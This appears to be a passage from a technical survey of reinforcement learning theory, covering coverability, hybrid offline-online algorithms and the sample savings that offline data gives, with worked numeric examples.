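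If the learner had the ideal dataset, fitted Q-iteration would also need a number of samples proportional to C_cov × log|F| / ε². By these bounds, having the data rather than exploring reduces the sample requirement only by factors that depend on the horizon. The difference in computing time is larger because GOLF, like other optimistic methods with a function class, needs a computationally intensive search.

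### Why the learner runs out of surprises

With high probability, Q\* is always a candidate, so GOLF's predictions are optimistic. The loss in episode t is therefore at most the average Bellman error of the chosen function f_t along its own policy's path, summed over steps. Exploration reduces this same quantity in Hy-Q.

At a fixed step, let d_t be the occupancy of the policy in episode t, D_t the sum of the occupancies of all earlier policies, and e_t the Bellman error of f_t. Since f_t fits the earlier records, the sum of D_t × e_t² over all states and actions is at most of order β. The errors are thus small where the learner has been, but the loss depends on the errors where it goes next. A change of measure connects the two by converting an average under one distribution into an average under another. It fails for a state and action that no earlier policy visited, because it would divide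 by zero.

Xie and colleagues therefore gave every state-action pair a burn-in phase. It lasts until D_t reaches C_cov × μ\*, where μ\* is the ideal data distribution. They did not try to show that every pair gets through this phase, only that the phase is cheap:

- Before the threshold, the pair's occupancies add up to less than C_cov × μ\*.
- The episode that crosses the threshold adds at most C_cov × μ\*, since no policy has a higher occupancy than that.
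- An error costs at most 1 per visit, so the pair costs at most 2 × C_cov × μ\* in total.

Adding this up over all pairs gives 2 × C_cov, however many states there are. In the two-state process, the burn-in at step 2 adds up to at most 7.2 over the learner's lifetime.

After burn-in comes the stable phase, where the change of measure works. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total of the average errors by

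√(sum of d_t² / D_t) × √(sum of D_t × e_t²),

where both sums run over episodes and state-action pairs. The right-hand factor is at most of order √(βT). The left-hand factor measures how often the learner goes somewhere that it has seldom been before.

For a single pair, the sum of d_t / D_t over the stable phase grows only like log T, because each d_t adds to D_t and makes later terms smaller. If every policy visits the pair as often as any policy can, the terms are roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 14 over a million episodes. The sum in the proof has d_t² instead of d_t. Bounding one factor of d_t by the pair's highest occupancy and summing over all pairs gives cumulative reachability times log T. Since cumulative reachability equals coverability, the left-hand factor is of order √(C_cov log T). Multiplying it by the right-hand factor and summing over the H steps gives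 the regret bound.

### Images and irrelevant noise

Coverability stays small in block MDPs with few hidden states, no matter how many observations those states produce. An exogenous block MDP also has a hidden part that the actions do not affect, such as traffic in the background of a camera image. This part may follow its own patterns over time.

Suppose a camera films the two-state process against a million equally likely backgrounds. Step 2 now has four million combinations of state, background and action. No policy can reach Right in front of a particular background with a probability above 0.8 in a million, so the sum over all combinations is still 3.6. A policy can react to the background and so correlate the state with it, but Efroni and colleagues had shown in 2021 that this cannot raise the highest occupancy of any combination. Splitting a hidden state into many possible images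 also leaves the sum unchanged, because each image takes a fixed share of that state's occupancy.

Coverability is therefore at most the number of controllable hidden states times the number of actions, and GOLF's regret depends on the noise only through the size of the function class. Earlier guarantees for such environments required deterministic transitions or severely restricted the observations. GOLF's guarantee instead requires a complete function class, and Xie and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to construct one for every such problem. They call the result a "luckiness" guarantee because it applies when the class happens to be complete.

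GOLF also differs under noise from algorithms that test functions by their average Bellman error. Those algorithms need only realizability, but positive errors in some states can cancel negative errors in others. Xie and colleagues give an environment with coverability of at most 6 and a class of d functions. Each wrong function has an average error of 1/2 along its own policy's path and exactly 0 along the other wrong functions' paths. OLIVE, an algorithm of this type, has to try the wrong functions one by one, which takes a number of episodes proportional to d. Squared errors cannot cancel, so GOLF's regret bound depends on d only through log d, which is about 14 when d is a million. Bilinear rank, on which Hy-Q's guarantee depends, has the same weakness as OLIVE.

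### Coverage that helps only a learner who has the data

Single-policy concentrability, a less demanding kind of coverage, is not enough to make exploration efficient. In every environment, even the million-leaf tree, records of the optimal policy would have C\* = 1, so the fact that such a dataset could exist gives the learner no information. But a learner that has the dataset can use pessimism to learn from it when there are few states. Liu and colleagues list a 2021 result that extends this to large state spaces if the function class is complete and contains the value functions of all policies, not only of the best.

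Coverage of Bellman errors is a more promising candidate. It requires a constant C such that, for every function in the class and every policy, the squared Bellman errors along the policy's path, summed over the steps, are at most C times those on the data. With such data and a complete class, an offline learner needs only about H² C log|F| / ε² records per step. The condition looks like a natural replacement for all-policy concentrability, since it applies to every policy but is unaffected by differences that no function in the class can express.

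Xie and colleagues proved that the mere existence of such data does not help an online learner. Their environments are trees with two actions per state, where only one action at one leaf gives a reward of 1. At each step, the class contains every function that assigns 1 to one state-action pair and 0 to all others. The class is complete because one step of dynamic programming moves the 1 back to the pair that leads to that state.

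The imagined dataset contains only the path to the reward. Any function other than Q\* has an error of 1 somewhere on this path, because a function with no error there must assign 1 to the rewarded pair at the last step, 1 to the pair that leads to it at the step before, and so on back to the start, which makes it Q\*. The squared errors of any other function therefore add up to at least 1 on the data, and to at most H under any policy. The constant C is therefore at most H, or 20 in a tree with twenty steps.

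An offline learner with one record from each step of this path can identify Q\* immediately, but an online learner faces a bandit with about a million arms. If the reward's position is random, the online learner needs about 940,000 episodes to find the reward with 90% probability. In general, the lower bound on the number of episodes is the smallest of the number of states, a term exponential in H and a term exponential in C.

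The following table compares the two situations for a Bellman-complete class.

| What the data would cover | The learner has the data | The learner knows only that such data could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Fitted Q-iteration succeeds | GOLF succeeds |
| Bellman errors, added up over the steps | An offline version of GOLF succeeds | Some problems take exponentially many episodes |
| The optimal policy only | Pessimism succeeds under further assumptions | No help, since this is true of every environment |

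A valuable dataset may thus come from an environment that is easy to explore anyway, or it may contain the result of a search that the learner would otherwise have to do itself. Having the data saves an exponential number of episodes only in the second case.

The tree example works only because the coverage condition adds up errors over the steps. If coverage had to hold at each step separately, the same dataset would not satisfy it. A wrong function can have its only on-path error at step 20 and an off-path error at step 19, where the data show no error. Xie and colleagues left open whether coverage of Bellman errors at every step would be enough for online learning.

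### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

The original analysis of GOLF used the Bellman–Eluder dimension, which counts how many times in a row a new policy can reveal an error above some threshold in a function that had small errors on all earlier policies. It uses average errors, so noise can make it as large as OLIVE's number of trials. Xie and colleagues found that switching to squared errors does not fully fix the measure, because it would still count errors without accounting for their size.

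They illustrate this with two problems, given here with numbers for a million episodes. The first is a bandit with 100 arms, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.51 and the others with probability 0.50. The second is the environment with a rare state, where one of the 100 actions gives a reward of 1. The squared version of the dimension is about 100 in both. No algorithm can guarantee a regret much below 10,000 in the bandit, but GOLF's regret in the second problem is of order 1,000, up to logarithmic factors.

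The difference is how quickly evidence accumulates. A wrong value for an arm of the bandit causes an error of 0.01 on every pull, so the squared errors add up to 1 after 10,000 pulls. A wrong value in the rare state causes an error of 1 in every hundredth episode, so the squared errors add up to 1 after only 100 episodes.

The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) accounts for this. For each episode, it divides the square of the average error on the new policy by the total squared error on all earlier policies, or by 1 if that total is smaller than 1. The SEC is the largest possible sum of these ratios over all sequences of functions and policies. GOLF's regret is at most of order H × √(SEC × T × log(TH|F|/δ)). The SEC is at most of order C_cov × log T, and it is also small whenever the Bellman–Eluder dimension is, so one theorem covers environments where either C_cov or the Bellman–Eluder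 dimension is small.

### Density ratios instead of completeness

Completeness remains the most questionable assumption in these results, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that one can rarely verify it in advance. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with an assumption about a second function class, as Zhan and colleagues had done for offline learning. This class, W, must contain the occupancy ratio d_π / d_π′ for every pair of policies that the learner might run.

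Their algorithm, GLOW, is optimistic like GOLF but tests candidates differently. The Bellman error of Q\* is zero everywhere, so every weighted average of it is zero too. GLOW keeps a function if its weighted average error on past records is close to zero for all the weights in W. Suppose earlier policies stayed in Right in 10% of episodes and a new policy would do so in 80%. Giving the records from those episodes a weight of 8 makes them count as much as they would under the new policy. If W contains the right weights, the test measures the error under the new policy before the learner has tried it. The environment's randomness does not bias these averages, so GLOW has no variance to subtract and does not need completeness.

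A ratio is infinite, however, if the new policy goes somewhere that no earlier policy went. GLOW cuts off all weights at a cap that rises in proportion to the number of episodes. A low cap misses more of the error on new paths, while a high one makes the averages noisier. Coverability guarantees that the total loss from the cut-off is small over all episodes, even though it may be large in some. With the best choice of cap, GLOW needs about

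H² C_cov log(|F||W|/δ) / ε²

episodes, provided W also contains the ratios for mixtures of policies. If it contains only the ratios for pairs, the bound rises to H⁴ C_cov² log(|F||W|/δ) / ε⁴. With H = 10, C_cov = 6, ε = 0.1 and a logarithm of 28, the two formulas give 1.7 million and 100 billion episodes. In the cheaper case the cap reaches 600 by the end.

Whether W is easier to provide than a complete class depends on the problem. W requires less than a full model of the environment, but the learner still has to represent how each policy's path differs from every other policy's. Like GOLF, GLOW requires a search that is not efficient in general.

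A learner needs neither completeness nor W if it can return to states it has already visited, as in many simulators. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the SimGolf algorithm then needs only coverability and realizability. By trying the same action many times from the same state, the learner can directly estimate the result of one step of dynamic programming, so it can calculate Bellman errors without a second regression.

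The question still seems open for ordinary online learning. Amortila and colleagues listed it as unsolved in 2024, and later work has kept the completeness assumption. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) uses coverability to bound a newer measure of complexity, but only for complete classes. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) also assumes coverability and completeness.

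### Turning offline algorithms into hybrid ones

The same 2024 work by Amortila and colleagues gives a general method for hybrid learning called H₂O (hybrid-to-offline). It follows much the same loop as Hy-Q but can use other offline algorithms instead of fitted Q-iteration.

The recipe works if the offline algorithm's loss depends only on how well its data cover the optimal policy and the algorithm's output policy. Fitted Q-iteration meets this condition when its function class is complete. C\* bounds how poorly the dataset covers the optimal policy. The output policy may be badly covered in some rounds, but coverability limits how often this happens, by the same kind of argument as in the proof for GOLF. For suitable offline algorithms, the average loss then shrinks in proportion to √((C\* + C_cov)/T).

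Using density ratios in this recipe gives HyGLOW. It needs about (C\* + C_cov) × log(|F||W|/δ) / ε² episodes, times a power of the horizon. The stated result gives H⁴ for the number of rounds but H² for the number of episodes, although each round has one episode. HyGLOW does not have to search for the most optimistic function. If both classes are linear, its central optimization problem can be solved in polynomial time except for the cap on the weights, which convex relaxations can handle.

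This bound is no smaller than GLOW's, which contains C_cov alone. Under these guarantees, the dataset makes the computation easier but does not reduce the number of episodes.

Amortila and colleagues also explain when an offline algorithm can explore without an initial dataset. The algorithm's loss must depend only on how well the data cover the policy it outputs, which is typical of optimistic algorithms. Running such an algorithm repeatedly on data from its own earlier policies solves the online problem whenever coverability is small. GOLF and GLOW both work this way. Offline researchers had ignored such algorithms because they are hard to compute and, on a fixed dataset, need coverage of every policy.

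### Collecting a covering dataset

*Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) presents algorithms that, unlike GOLF, are designed to produce the ideal dataset. The learner looks for a mixture of policies whose data would cover every policy, so that it can later optimize any reward function with an offline method.

The largest ratio is the wrong target for this purpose, because the ideal data distribution may be one that no mixture of policies can produce. Suppose there are infinitely many policies, and policy number i does something unique with probability 2^(−i) but otherwise acts like the rest. Coverability is at most 2. Yet any mixture has to give most policies a tiny weight, so the ratio for their unique actions has no upper limit. L₁-coverage therefore uses the average ratio along each policy's path:

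max over π of the average, along π's path, of d_π / (d_p + ε × d_π),

where d_p is the occupancy of the mixture and ε makes the measure ignore places that the mixture reaches relatively rarely. In the example, the large ratios occur so seldom that they hardly affect the average. The best achievable value is never higher than coverability. In the two-state process with ε = 0 it is 3.33, compared with 3.6, and tossing a coin at every step achieves it.

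If the environment is known, the learner can build a good mixture of policies one at a time. In each round, it assigns high rewards to states and actions that the policies chosen so far rarely reach, finds the best policy for those rewards, and adds it to the mixture. After 1/ε rounds, the mixture's coverage is within a logarithmic factor of coverability. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard software can solve it.

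For an unknown environment, the algorithm CODEX repeatedly estimates a model from its data, builds a mixture of policies for that model and runs one of them. In each episode, the mixture either covers the real environment well or reveals a mistake in the model. CODEX was the first method for exploring under low coverability to be efficient in both samples and computation, given efficient subroutines for estimation and planning. It assumes a class of models that contains the true environment. A variant, CODEX.W, instead uses classes of weight functions and value functions.

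The guarantee is far from practical. CODEX needs about H⁸ C_cov³ log|M| / ε⁴ episodes, where |M| is the number of models, to reach an L₁-coverage of at most 12 × H × C_cov. With H = 10 and C_cov = 6, this bound is 720. But L₁-coverage never exceeds 1/ε by definition, so the guarantee adds nothing unless ε is below 1/720. At ε = 1/720, the formula gives about 8 × 10²² episodes if log|M| is 14. Amortila and colleagues expect that a better analysis would lower the exponents.

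They tested only the version for known environments, on MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car must build momentum to leave a valley. Their mixture reached about twice as many distinct states as either uniform exploration or MaxEnt, a method designed to spread visits as evenly as possible, and only the mixture explored both hills. MaxEnt's visits had higher entropy, meaning they were more evenly spread, but reached fewer states, so entropy is a poor measure of coverage.

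## How many online episodes a dataset can save, 2022 to 2025

The guarantees for Hy-Q and HyGLOW show how a dataset can make learning easier to compute, but not how many online episodes it saves. It should save some, since a learner has no reason to repeat what the data already covers. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups quantified the savings. These depend on the task as well as the data, because a learner that only has to find a good policy needs different data from one that must prove its policy is good or collect high reward while it learns.

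### The offline-to-online coefficient

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) takes the dataset as given and counts only online episodes. *Policy Finetuning* also counted every run of the reference policy, so its "either offline or online" lower bound does not apply here. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano study linear MDPs, where expected rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features φ(s, a). Linear functions are then Bellman complete, which excludes the hard examples that rely on an incomplete function class.

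At a given step, let φ_π be the average feature vector of policy π, Λ_off the sum of φφᵀ over the records, and Λ the average of φφᵀ under some mixture of exploration policies. After T online episodes, the offline-to-online coefficient is

min over Λ of [ max over π of φ_πᵀ (TΛ + Λ_off)⁻¹ φ_π / max(V\* − V(π), ε)² ],

where V(π) is the expected reward of π and V\* that of the best policy. The numerator measures how uncertain the old and new records together leave the learner about π. The denominator measures how much uncertainty is acceptable, since a rough estimate is enough to rule out a policy that is far below the best. The learner needs a T large enough to bring the coefficient down to 1/β, where β grows with d, H and the required confidence.

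In a bandit, this means that each arm needs about β / max(gap, ε)² pulls, old and new together, where the gap is the difference between its average reward and that of the best arm. With β = 10 and ε = 0.05, a bandit with three arms could look like this:

| Arm | Gap | Pulls required | Records in the data | New pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
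| C | 0.5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The learner needs 640 new pulls instead of 5,040. Arm C has no records, but it accounts for few of the new pulls because it performs so poorly.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano proved that for some problems and datasets, no algorithm can do with fewer online episodes than this count, added up over the steps. Their own algorithm, FTPedel, achieves the count up to powers of H and an extra term of order 1/ε^(8/5). It works by elimination:

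1. Start with a list of policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one.
2. At each step, explore only where the old records leave too much uncertainty about the policies still on the list.
3. Estimate the value of every remaining policy from all the records, and drop those that are clearly worse than the best.
4. Halve the tolerated error and go back to line 2, until it reaches ε.

Even with poor data, FTPedel's bound is never much worse than that of the online algorithm it extends. Hy-Q's bound, by contrast, grows when coverage is poor and stops improving once its coverage coefficient falls below 1. But the number of policies FTPedel has to go through is exponential in d and H, so it is feasible only for tiny problems. It also assumes that exploration can reach every direction of the feature space.

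The guarantee is also weak for problems with few states, as Li and colleagues pointed out. In a tabular problem, each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA. The worst-case bound, of order d²H⁶/ε², is then H³SA times the best online bound. With 100 states, 20 actions and ten steps, that factor is two million.

### Old records for one state, new ones for another

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano also constructed an example in which neither the dataset nor online exploration is enough alone. The learner moves from the start to one of two states and chooses one of three actions, which ends the episode. In the first state, the actions are so similar that finding the best takes on the order of 1/ε² trials of each, but the dataset contains enough trials. In the second state, a few trials of each action would identify the best one, but the dataset contains only one of the three actions.

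A learner with only the dataset has to guess in the second state, and its expected loss is of order √ε. A learner without the dataset needs about 1/ε² episodes because of the first state. FTPedel needs at most about 1/ε^(8/5) episodes. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 the offline learner's expected loss is 0.1, the online learner needs about 10,000 episodes, and FTPedel needs at most about 1,600.

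The exponent 8/5 reflects the episodes FTPedel uses to learn how to explore. A better algorithm might save more, since the example requires only a constant number of new trials in the second state.

### Finding a good policy and proving that it is good

Pessimistic methods need data covering only one good policy, but the offline-to-online coefficient includes every policy because FTPedel must both find a good policy and verify that it is good.

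Wagenmaker and Pacchiano call an algorithm verifiable if it decides when to stop and, on every problem in the class, its final policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. For unverifiable learning, they count the episodes until the algorithm's policies are good and stay good, even if the learner cannot tell that this has happened. For example, if all arms of a bandit are within ε of each other, an unverifiable learner needs no data because any arm is good enough, but a verifiable learner must still test every arm.

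A verifiable learner can need far more online pulls than a pessimistic one, even when the data cover the best policy perfectly. Suppose a bandit has 20 arms, the best with mean reward 1 and the others with mean reward 1 − 3ε, and a large dataset contains only the best arm. A pessimistic learner picks the right arm without new pulls. A verifiable learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² pulls of each of the other 19 arms, because any of them might be better. With ε = δ = 0.05 and ignoring constants, that is about 1,200 pulls per arm and 22,800 in total.

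A dataset can sometimes provide the proof by itself. It has to cover every policy, but bad policies need much less coverage than good ones. In the three-arm bandit, 4,000 records of A, 1,000 of B and 40 of C would be enough. This requirement is weaker than ordinary all-policy concentrability, but Wagenmaker and Pacchiano also need the data to extend in every feature direction, which they consider an artefact of their proof.

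They also studied how to check a policy that comes from elsewhere, such as an engineer's design. Checking takes about as many online episodes as learning, except that a policy much worse than the best one fails the test early.

Records of an excellent policy can make further exploration unnecessary for someone who only needs to use the resulting policy, but they help little when someone must first show that no better policy exists. Much of the disagreement over how useful expert data are comes from this difference in goals.

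### When the data miss a small part of the best policy's path

Li and colleagues dropped the proof requirement and obtained much better bounds for problems with few states. Their bounds use single-policy partial concentrability, C\*(σ), the coefficient described earlier, which is computed after setting aside a fraction σ of the optimal policy's occupancy. Hσ is the average number of steps per episode that the optimal policy spends in the part set aside. Raising σ lets the learner ignore more of the badly covered places, so C\*(σ) falls or stays the same.

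The algorithm has three stages, and the first two don't use rewards:

1. Spend a third of the online episodes on learning to estimate the occupancy of any policy. Use half of the old records to estimate the occupancy of the data.
2. Compute two mixtures of policies, one that imitates the dataset and one that explores the environment. Run each for another third of the online episodes.
3. Apply a pessimistic offline method to the other half of the old records and the new records from stage 2.

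The learner imitates the dataset because it doesn't know which policy produced it. If that policy was an expert, imitation provides more expert data. The exploring mixture fills the gaps. For small ε, the final policy is within ε of the best if, up to constants and logarithms,

- old and new episodes together number at least H³ S C\*(σ)/ε², and
- new episodes number at least H³ S A min(Hσ, 1)/ε².

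The bound on the total is the usual offline requirement, applied to the covered part of the optimal policy's path. The other bound is the number of episodes pure online learning needs, multiplied by Hσ. This factor arises because errors in a region matter only in proportion to how often the optimal policy visits it. Values vary by at most H at each step, so the uncovered part contributes a variance of at most Hσ × H², compared with about H² for a whole episode.

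Suppose there are 100 states, 20 actions and ten steps. The data cover the optimal policy with a ratio of 2 except in one state, where the ratio is 200. The optimal policy visits that state at a single step in 1% of episodes. Ordinary C\* is 200, so an offline learner needs about 20,000,000/ε² episodes, ten times as many as an online learner. Excluding the rare state gives Hσ = 0.01 and a coefficient of 2. The hybrid learner then needs 200,000/ε² episodes in total, of which 20,000/ε² must be collected online.

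The three-stage method's saving disappears when the optimal policy spends a whole step per episode outside the data. In the earlier ten-step example for HOOVI, where the data covered only the first nine steps, Hσ is 1 if the data contains none of the right actions for the last step. The three-stage method's bound for new episodes is then 2,000,000/ε², the same as without data, while HOOVI needs 188,000/ε² episodes in all. The three-stage method is therefore better for gaps at any step in places the optimal policy rarely visits, and HOOVI is better for a complete gap at the end of the episode.

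The method's bounds also apply only when both datasets exceed a threshold that is polynomial in the size of the problem, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is large. Computing time is polynomial too, but the first stage takes on the order of H⁷S⁸A³ operations, or about 10²⁷ in the example.

### Adding the dataset to an optimistic learner

DISC-GOLF, which Tan and Xu present in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, is much simpler. It gives the optimistic algorithm GOLF the offline data before the first episode, which is known as a warm start, and then runs GOLF as usual. GOLF starts with a smaller set of candidate functions because they must also fit the offline data.

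The analysis divides all combinations of state, action and step into a covered and an uncovered part. Let c_off be the all-policy concentrability of the data on the covered part, measured by Bellman errors, and c_on the sequential extrapolation coefficient restricted to the uncovered part. With N_off old and N_on new episodes, the regret is at most of order

√(βH⁴) × [ √(c_off × N_on² / N_off) + √(c_on × N_on) ],

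where β is now GOLF's threshold for candidates, which grows with the logarithm of the size of the function class.

As in GOLF's original analysis, optimism bounds the loss by the Bellman errors along the learner's path. On the covered part, every remaining candidate fits the N_off episodes in the dataset, so its average error per episode is at most of order √(c_off/N_off). Over N_on episodes, these errors add up to the left-hand term. On the uncovered part, the errors shrink as the learner explores, as they would without a dataset.

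The algorithm never uses the division, and the bound holds for every way of dividing the combinations, including the best one. With few old records, the best division may leave the covered part empty, which gives the ordinary online bound.

In a tabular problem, c_on is roughly the number of state-action pairs at a step that the dataset doesn't cover. Suppose there are 100 states and 20 actions, which makes 2,000 pairs, and a million old episodes visit 1,900 of them equally often and never visit the rest. Over 10,000 new episodes, the two terms in brackets are at most about 440 and 1,000, compared with 4,470 without data. The warm start therefore reduces the bound by about two thirds.

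An expert's records would help far less. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, its records cover at most 100 of the 2,000 pairs. Even unlimited records would reduce the bound by only 2.5%, because c_on would still be 1,900. The reduction is small because Tan and Xu require the data to cover all policies on the covered part, whereas Li and colleagues require coverage of only the optimal policy. Tan and Xu list this as a limitation of their approach.

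The paper also reports two simulations of warm starts with other optimistic algorithms. The first was a forest-management problem with four states, in which the learner decides each year whether to cut the trees or let them grow. When the old records came from a poor policy, the warm-started learner spent more of its time on the part those records didn't cover than a learner that started without data. The second was a small version of Tetris with 200 old episodes of random play. There, the warm-started learner needed fewer new episodes to reach a given level of coverage.

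### Beating the best online bound in linear problems

In tabular problems, DISC-GOLF's regret bound can be up to H²SA times the best known online bound, so it doesn't prove that a warm start beats the best online algorithm. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2024) proves that it does in linear problems, by applying the same division to an online algorithm that is already optimal.

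Their warm-started algorithm is called HYRULE. Instead of pairs, the analysis counts dimensions: if the uncovered part spans d_on of the d feature dimensions, the regret is at most of order

√(c_off² × dH³ × N_on² / N_off) + √(d_on × dH³ × N_on).

The best possible bound without data is √(d²H³ × N_on). With a very large dataset, the right-hand term dominates, and the learner needs only d_on/d as many online episodes for the same average loss. If the data cover 45 of 60 dimensions well, d_on/d is 15/60, so the learner needs a quarter as many online episodes.

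However, the theorem requires the old and new episodes each to number at least about d¹³H¹⁴, which is about 10³⁷ for 60 dimensions and ten steps. It proves that data can overcome the online lower bound in principle, but gives no guarantee at any realistic number of episodes.

Tan and colleagues also give an algorithm, RAPPEL, that works in the opposite order. It first explores without regard to rewards until the combined records cover the feature space to a chosen tolerance, then runs a pessimistic offline method. RAPPEL returns a single fixed policy, whereas HYRULE's guarantee for its final policy holds only if that policy is drawn at random from those it has tried. Tan and colleagues argue that a fixed policy is preferable in medicine, where deploying a randomized one may be unacceptable. But RAPPEL's exploration does not account for how well patients would do in the meantime, so HYRULE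 is the better choice when the outcome of every episode matters.

### What an old episode is worth

The formulas so far have separate terms for old and new episodes. Huang, Li and colleagues combined them in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025). With N₀ old and N₁ new episodes, the loss of their final policy is at most of order

1/√(N₀/C + N₁),

times a factor that depends on the problem and the algorithm. An old episode is therefore worth 1/C of a new one. If the dataset has 100,000 episodes and C = 20, it counts as 5,000 online episodes.

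Here C is the squared error in estimating the optimal policy's value from the data, divided by the squared error in estimating the value of the policy that produced the data. In a bandit where the best arm makes up 5% of 100,000 records, the first estimate is the average reward over the best arm's 5,000 records, and the second is the average over all 100,000. If rewards are equally variable, C is 20. Dividing 100,000 by 20 gives 5,000 effective episodes, which is the number of records of the best arm.

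The dataset saves a fixed number of episodes, so the saving matters less as the required accuracy rises. A learner that would need 6,000 online episodes without the dataset needs 1,000 with it, and one that would need 20,000 needs 15,000. At an accuracy that takes a million episodes, the same saving of 5,000 is only 0.5% of the total.

The algorithm also uses a warm start. In each round, it estimates the value of every policy from all the offline and online data so far. It explores optimistically, adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and running the policy with the highest total. At the end, it chooses pessimistically, subtracting the allowance instead and returning the policy with the highest result.

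Huang and colleagues proved a matching lower bound using a two-armed contextual bandit, so no algorithm can improve on the formula for all problems. But in problems with many actions, 5,000 new episodes may be too low a value for the 100,000 old ones. In tabular problems with small ε, the best offline methods need about C\*/A times as many episodes as the best online ones, which suggests that an old episode is worth A/C\* of a new one. With 20 actions and C\* = 20, the 100,000 old episodes would be worth 100,000 new ones. The general formula gives a lower value because its proof uses the same factor for both kinds of episode, and in tabular problems that factor includes the number of actions.

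When coverage is missing, C grows with the dataset. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in 2% of episodes the optimal policy takes an action that is missing from the data. That policy's value then remains uncertain by about 0.01 however many records there are, while the error for the policy that collected the data keeps shrinking. By the definition of C, the dataset is never equivalent to more than about 2,500 online episodes, even if it contains billions of records.

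### Low regret requires records of bad policies

Huang and colleagues found that the same dataset can be excellent for finding a good policy and nearly useless for keeping regret low. Their regret bound is of order

N₁/√(N₀/C⁻ + N₁),

where C⁻ is the largest coefficient of any policy that is noticeably worse than the best. Coverage of the optimal policy doesn't appear in this formula at all.

This example again uses 100,000 old episodes and 5,000 new ones, and leaves out the common factor. If an optimal policy produced the data and the bad policies do entirely different things, C⁻ is infinite and the bound is √5,000, or about 71, the same as with no old data. If the data cover all the bad policies, the bound falls to 50 when C⁻ = 20 and to 21 when C⁻ = 2.

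Copying the expert would avoid all regret, but the learner has no information that the data come from an expert. An algorithm that works for every dataset has to test the alternatives, and it loses reward with each test. The same obstacle made verifiable learning require so much exploration in the 20-arm example, where records of the best arm gave no information about the other 19. Records of bad policies, however, reduce regret because the learner no longer has to try those policies itself.

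Huang and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory on two small problems, a linear contextual bandit with 100 actions and a three-step problem with five states and ten actions. For each problem, they generated data with an optimal policy and two increasingly random ones. The optimal policy's data led to the best final policies but the highest regret of the three. In the three-step problem, that regret was slightly higher than with no data. The optimal policy's data had reduced the learner's uncertainty about the good actions, so it spent more episodes on the bad ones, which were still uncertain.

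### When to switch from pessimism to optimism

That last result suggests that optimism is the wrong way to use expert data if the learner has only a few episodes. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this question for bandits. It compares UCB, the standard optimistic rule, which judges each arm by the upper end of its range of plausible averages, with LCB, the pessimistic rule, which uses the lower end.

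They measured regret against both the best arm and the logging policy, which produced the data. The logging policy is often the one in current use, so a new method should at least not do worse. Regret against the best arm does not show this risk. By that measure, UCB is optimal in the worst case for every number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

The worst-case figures here are for a dataset with 9,900 records of one arm and 100 of the other, and they omit constants and logarithms. In a single round, UCB can lose 0.1 relative to the logging policy, because it may try the rare arm and have no later round in which to use what it learns. LCB can lose only about 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB's regret against the best arm is at most about 100, while LCB's can be 1,000, because LCB may keep choosing the other arm even when the rare arm is better. If the records are spread evenly over the arms,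 UCB is at least as good by both measures.

Their algorithm, OTO, switches between the rules using an exploration budget. Every round of LCB adds a small amount to the budget, and every round of UCB subtracts the amount by which the chosen arm might fall short of a safe benchmark. If the number of rounds is known, OTO counts the additions from future rounds in advance. OTO follows UCB when the budget is positive and LCB otherwise.

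Suppose the credit is 0.01 per round, and the lower end for the arm UCB would choose is 0.2 below that of the safe arm. Each trial of that arm then uses 20 rounds of credit. With ten rounds in total, OTO stays with the safe arm. With 1,000, it starts exploring immediately and has enough credit for about 50 trials, even if the arm's lower end never rises. If the number of rounds is unknown, OTO starts by assuming two and doubles that number each time it is reached.

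Sentenac and colleagues proved that OTO's regret against the logging policy stays within a constant factor of the bound for LCB. Its regret against the best arm has about the same bound as UCB's, plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A parameter α sets the size of the credit, so a larger α gives more exploration and less protection. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in their experiments. The theory covers only separate arms, though *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) studies the same setting for linear bandits.

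### Coefficients that nobody can measure

These exchange rates are hard to use in practice because they depend on C or σ, which, like C\*, nobody can calculate from the data alone. Someone with 100,000 recorded episodes therefore can't tell whether to plan for 1,000 new ones or 15,000.

Most of the algorithms don't need these numbers. The three-stage method of Li and colleagues meets its bound for the best σ without needing σ as an input. DISC-GOLF and HYRULE likewise meet their bounds for the best division into covered and uncovered parts, and the method of Huang and colleagues never uses C. RAPPEL is an exception, because its user has to choose the tolerance for exploration. Tan and colleagues suggest looking at the eigenvalues of the dataset's feature matrix to see how many dimensions the data cover.

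This answers the objection only in part. An adaptive algorithm makes good use of however many online episodes it is given, but it doesn't show whether that number was large enough. Determining when to stop requires a verifiable method, which needs extra exploration.

Coverage of all policies is easier to measure than coverage of the best one, at least in a bandit. Huang and colleagues note that N₀/C⁻ is then the number of records of the rarest arm. In problems with several steps, counting records is not enough, because the learner also has to find out how often other policies would reach each state. The first stage of Li and colleagues' method uses new episodes to do this.

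Old records may be biased, meaning that their rewards come from different distributions than the new ones. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) proves that without a known bound on the bias, any adaptive algorithm that uses such records needs, in some cases, more new pulls than the best method that ignores them.

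## Coverage and online sampling in language model fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

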